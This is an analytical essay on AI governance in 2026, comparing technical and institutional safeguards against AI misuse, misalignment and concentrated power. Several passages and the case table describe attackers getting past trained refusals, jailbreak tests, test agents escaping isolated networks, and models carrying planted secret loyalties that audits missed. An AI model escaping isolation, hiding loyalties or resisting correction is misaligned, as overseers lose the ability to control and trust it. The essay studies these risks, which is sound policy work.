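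Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump can still veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

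The White House has also opposed state laws. A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent, but then the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to try again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes his objection to a three-year freeze: "three years is a lifetime in AI".

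### Cost, capture and expertise

The industry's main complaint is the cost of following many different laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with one national standard would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of SB 53.

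Matt Schruers, the group's head, argues more convincingly that small businesses may withdraw from a state if they can't afford to comply. This is a good reason to be careful with rules that cover every AI product. It is less relevant to SB 53's main duties, which apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. For those companies, delay matters more than the cost of compliance, since a regulator that can stop dangerous releases will sometimes stop safe ones too.

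Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that has spent millions on at least 48 congressional races and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development." Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the donation personal. Brockman has said that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation.

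AI companies can capture the rules meant to restrain them even if everyone involved is sincere. The accord's signatories will meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and they will probably find the standards they already follow the most reasonable. If Congress later copies those standards into law, as the accord anticipates, the law could satisfy the companies without restraining any of them. But leaving companies without rules would give them even more control. The risk of capture is a reason to let someone other than the companies choose the auditors, and to let states keep stronger laws.

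The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Few officials have trained a frontier model, and the people who have can earn far more at the companies. The memorandum with OpenAI partly solves this by letting the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review certain major transactions. Experts also need information, and Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

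Employees could fill some of this gap because they have the expertise and the access. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling confidential information by sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a congressman who suspected retaliation. Nobody has published what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge which account is fairer.

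Before OpenAI dismissed them, three researchers asked its directors in a letter for safety audits by independent organisations. They warned that companies might lose the ability to observe how their models reason, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*. OpenAI said it fully agreed with the letter's recommendations.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not clearly protect employees who report the same information to a private safety group, even though such a group may understand the information better than the attorney general's staff.

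## Technical and institutional safeguards compared

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse requests from hackers, but it still helped some of them. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but he returned five days later. Technical and institutional safeguards both failed in the nine cases below, usually for different reasons.

| Case | Who directed the AI | What was wrong | Safeguard | What held or failed |
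|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 hacking campaign | State-backed spies | Intent | Trained refusals, account monitoring | Refusals failed, monitoring worked late |
| Boston biology trial | Novices standing in for attackers | Simulated intent | None (filters were off) | Lack of practical skill held most people back |
| FAR.AI's jailbreak tests | Researchers acting as attackers | Simulated intent | Refusals and filters | Held at two companies, mostly failed at two |
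| Grok's edited photos | X users, using a tool xAI had left open | Intent and care | Weak filters, British and EU law | Neither prevented the abuse |
| Hacking tests at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own staff | Care | Supposedly isolated networks | Isolation failed, and staff noticed late |
| Restricted release of Mythos | Vetted organisations | Possible bad intent among everyone else | Vetting | Outsiders reportedly got in, but defenders gained time |
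| Pentagon dispute | The US military | Accountability, which each side said the other lacked | Two bans in a contract | The Pentagon changed suppliers |
| AI-enabled coup (hypothetical) | A president or chief executive | Accountability | Audits, rules for models | Untested, but audits by conversation missed planted loyalties |
| OpenAI's board | The chief executive | Accountability | Power to dismiss him | Staff and Microsoft forced the board to give in |

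Counting successes here would mean little. Two of the cases are experiments, one is hypothetical, and the public knows about the others only because somebody disclosed them.

The kind of fault does seem to affect how well a safeguard works. The provider's technical safeguards provided much of the protection against people with bad intentions, but they worked far better at some companies than at others. In the disputes over accountability, the people a safeguard was meant to restrain could replace it or outlast it. A better filter would not have helped OpenAI's board, because a chief executive has a say in what the filters do.

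Carelessness is a different problem, because effective precautions existed but nobody used them. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the standard safeguards of its commercial products before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It had also given the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the technical safeguards used by the industry group's members, but leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. That scope is reasonable for a technical report, but the failures of July 2026 were in the areas it omits.

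### The case for technical safeguards first

The provider of a hosted model can change it for every user at once. X was slow to restrict Grok but still acted much faster than the regulators. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that companies along the AI supply chain differ in how well they can deal with misuse. A provider may see preparations for an attack that the victim may not notice until data disappears.

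The same paper describes misuse in which the agent's user is innocent. An attacker hijacks someone else's agent and uses it to reach that person's information. Attackers might also hijack agents inside AI companies to steal the companies' models. Punishing hijackers is difficult if nobody can identify them, so protection depends heavily on developers making agents harder to hijack.

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects developers to build AI of any level of intelligence that follows the intent of its instructions and reports honestly on what it did. He compares this with encryption, where a modestly longer key makes an attacker's task enormously harder. But he accepts that nobody yet knows whether extra computing power will improve AI's reliability at anything like that rate.

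Barak thinks the world can cope with some AI in the hands of careless or malicious people if responsible people direct the vast majority of it and society works to give defenders an advantage. He doesn't claim that obedience is enough, and engineering can't determine who the responsible people are.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes building AI that follows the law, whoever is using it. Such a system would refuse to trade on inside information or hack unlawfully. The paper argues that this might reduce risks more effectively than making companies disclose them. But legality often depends on facts the system can't check. Breaking into a network is legal for a tester who has the owner's permission, which is roughly what the GTG-1002 spies claimed to have. A law-abiding system would also carry out surveillance that the law fails to forbid, which is what Anthropic worried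 about with the Pentagon.

### The case for institutions first

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that successfully making AI obedient could increase the danger from people. They focus mainly on future AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task.

A would-be dictator could do little with a powerful AI system that ignored instructions, so training the system to follow them makes large-scale misuse possible. The same training methods would let whoever controlled the system change its goals later, whether that was its developer, a thief, or a government that pressured the developer's staff.

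Developers could give an AI system fixed values, including a determination to resist misuse. But if they got those values wrong, the system might also resist correction. If they instead designed the system to accept correction from them, it could accept it from whoever took their place.

Many institutional measures avoid this trade-off. Independent risk assessments, clear liability, identity checks on customers and less racing between companies could reduce both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see this as a substantial but not decisive reason to favour such measures over narrowly technical ones. They allow for exceptions. Government-funded research on making AI follow human goals, for example, could also help a dictator control it.

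The argument is speculative, as they admit, but they are right that engineers can't settle whom a powerful system should obey. The argument is less convincing as a reason to expect institutions to work, because a measure can avoid making either risk worse and still do very little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared American state bills on AI and found that the strictest had failed, while the modest ones that became law matched what the industry already did.

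Institutions can also be the source of the abuse. Wiblin (2026) has called for more government oversight of AI for years, but opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and rejected the accusation of hypocrisy. The two views are compatible because a law that binds every company is very different from a punishment for one that turned down a contract.

### The case for strengthening the targets

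Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that any restriction on models or their users can be the main defence. They set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because the rest of the plan exists only in the criminal's software. A model strict enough to stop the criminal would also refuse the marketer. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the protection to be where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and operating systems that limit what an intruder can do. They favour screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to protect against biological weapons. These defences work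 whichever model the attacker used, even if the attacker used none.

"AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that limiting access to AI would undermine resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. If only a few companies could offer powerful models, many businesses would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. A leak or a cheaper training method could also end the restriction suddenly, leaving people who had relied on it unprepared.

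The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about the economy but not their view of safety. He thinks AI's dangers are unusual because even developers can't foresee them, so governments may need to stop companies from selling some models. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that such limits would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. A longer delay would require control over open models and perhaps over what researchers may publish.

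Kapoor and Narayanan also point to older software that finds security flaws automatically. It has been far better than people at this for years and is free to download, yet it became mainly a tool for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

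Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, takes a position between theirs and Thompson's. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government could therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but not of everyone who can eventually afford a model that helps novices attack a power grid.

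Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous ability spreads. She supports short delays in releasing models if people use the time well, for example to train the operators of power and water systems, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She concedes that the time could be too short, especially if several new threats arrived together.

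The evidence from hacking in 2026 fits Toner's view. Mozilla used its early access well, but the backlog of repairs among Glasswing's partners shows how easily defenders can run out of time.

It is less clear whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defenders will gain more from AI than attackers. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker's agent can try thousands of small, badly maintained systems and make a profit even if nearly every attempt fails. They want defenders to develop hacking agents on closely supervised test networks and use what they learn to build purely defensive tools. The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic show that such supervision is difficult.

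The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes defensive agents that work inside the systems they protect and respond to misuse before it spreads. Such agents could help a hospital that has no security team. But if they can act without human approval, they can also shut down systems the hospital needs.

Resilience does little to protect some victims. A woman can't protect her photographs from Grok by improving her computer's security. Better software can't protect a country from its own president either, although Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience does include a free press and strong democratic institutions. They think governments neglect resilience because it takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president alone can issue an executive order against one company.

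### Why each kind of safeguard may need the other

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that proposed federal legislation depends on tests and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. If Congress overrode state laws before then, there could be a long period without working rules at either level.

Barak's essay shows the same dependence from the technical side. He worries that government AI might be too obedient to leak evidence of illegal spying, as Edward Snowden did, and might lack the independence of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm in 1983. Barak suggests that AI in government should put the constitution and other laws before an official's instructions, and that citizens should be able to request its prompts and messages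 under freedom-of-information law. Engineers could build such a system, but someone would have to make the government use it.

Several of the nine cases support the position that both kinds of safeguard matter. FAR.AI, for example, could identify weak safeguards but couldn't make a company improve them. However, this position doesn't help anyone choose between the two kinds. It is useful only when people use it to identify what a particular safeguard is missing.

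### The access dilemma in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers can show what is at stake in deciding how many people should have a dangerous capability. Suppose n people or organisations have it, and each has the same probability p of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them misuses it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

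If each person with access to a dangerous capability independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63% with 10,000 people and 0.5% with 50. Restricting access to 50 people therefore makes misuse more than 100 times less likely. If vetting also selected people who were ten times less likely to misuse the capability, the chance would fall to 0.05%.

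But this calculation leaves out how much harm each holder could do. A capability may be less dangerous in any one person's hands when thousands of people have it, because the others can use it to defend themselves. Someone with exclusive access might be able to overpower everyone else. The next table adds hypothetical damage figures.

| | 10,000 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one misuse | 63% | 0.5% |
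| Average number of misusers (n × p) | 1 | 0.005 |
| Damage per misuser | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Average damage per year | $10 million | $50 million |

Here the smaller group's expected damage is five times as high, even though misuse is much rarer. With these values of n and p, the smaller group is more dangerous whenever each of its 50 members can do more than 200 times as much damage as each of the 10,000.

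The few people who hold the capability may also be more likely to misuse it, since people who want power work hard to get into such positions. If each of the 50 holders had a 1 in 100 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Fifty organisations might rely on the same careless contractor, or 50 officials might answer to one president. In the extreme case, all 50 would misuse the capability together or not at all. The chance of any misuse would then be only 1 in 10,000, but if it happened, none of the 50 would be left to oppose it.

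Checks on power also depend on the independence of the people doing the checking. Suppose an order needs approval from five people, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of approving an illegal one. If they decide independently, all five will approve 1 in 100,000 illegal orders. If they always follow the same leader, they will approve 1 in 10. OpenAI's two boards have a similar weakness because their membership overlaps.

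### When well-meaning people act alone

The same formula applies to honest mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with some random error. If they don't coordinate, the most optimistic person's estimate decides what happens. The larger the group, the more likely it is that this person is badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

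Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is beneficial. In a group of four, the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50%.

A historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but one person was enough to cause an infestation. Similarly, if three developers decide against publishing a dangerous model's parameters and a fourth goes ahead, the first three have done little more than delay the release.

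Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. They could share their reasons, hold a vote or defer to existing laws. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

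The opposite problem arises if a good plan needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person can block it. A rule that required every AI company to agree before any of them could release a model would have this flaw.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise another objection to the principle of conformity, this one historical. Much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries, and the principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of independent action better than its failures, and that such action may have been useful mainly because past societies suppressed too much of it.

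This objection is strong for whistleblowers. An engineer who finds a secret loyalty in a model shouldn't wait for most colleagues to agree before reporting it, because others can investigate and correct a mistaken report. The objection is weak for irreversible releases, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

AI developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors aren't fully independent. The curse may therefore be weaker among them than in the model, but their agreement is also less reassuring. If every company relies on tests that miss the same danger, even a unanimous vote could be wrong.

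### Which safeguard suits which actor

The right combination depends on who is directing the AI and who could stop them.

| Who directs the AI | Technical measures | What institutions need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user of a hosted model | Filters, monitoring, identity checks | Set a minimum standard for all providers |
| Malicious user of an open model | Filtered training data, stronger targets | Review dangerous capabilities before release, pay for defences |
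| Careless developer | Isolated test networks, logs, automatic shutdown | Inspect the tests and make the developer pay for damage |
| Company leader | Tamper-proof training records, model fingerprints | Provide auditors the leader can't dismiss and a regulator that can intervene |
| Government | Models that refuse illegal orders, approval by several people | Define the limits in law and enforce them through independent courts |

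Filters and identity checks need an institution to decide which uses are acceptable and who qualifies for an exception. In June 2026, the US government took on much of this role before it had clear rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the government's limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a de facto licensing scheme. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting but argues that it must be predictable and treat companies equally. Otherwise, officials who favour one company over another could block a safe model and approve a dangerous one.

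Verification matters most when the person who controls a safeguard also has a reason to weaken it. Developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards and monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outsiders often have to rely on the developers' own claims. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, and it includes an emergency power, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still considers it mainly "a visibility bill".

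Inspectors also need to look beyond finished products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, much as governments regulate banks and insurers, because rules for particular models or uses can miss important risks. This approach would cover the careless tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, which did damage without any product launch. It would also cover secret loyalties, which an executive might plant in a model long before anyone outside the company saw it.

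Laws are hardest to enforce against a government, because the officials who enforce them also work for it. Courts and legislatures can resist a leader only if enough of those officials obey them instead. Replacing those officials with AI that obeys the leader would therefore weaken the law.
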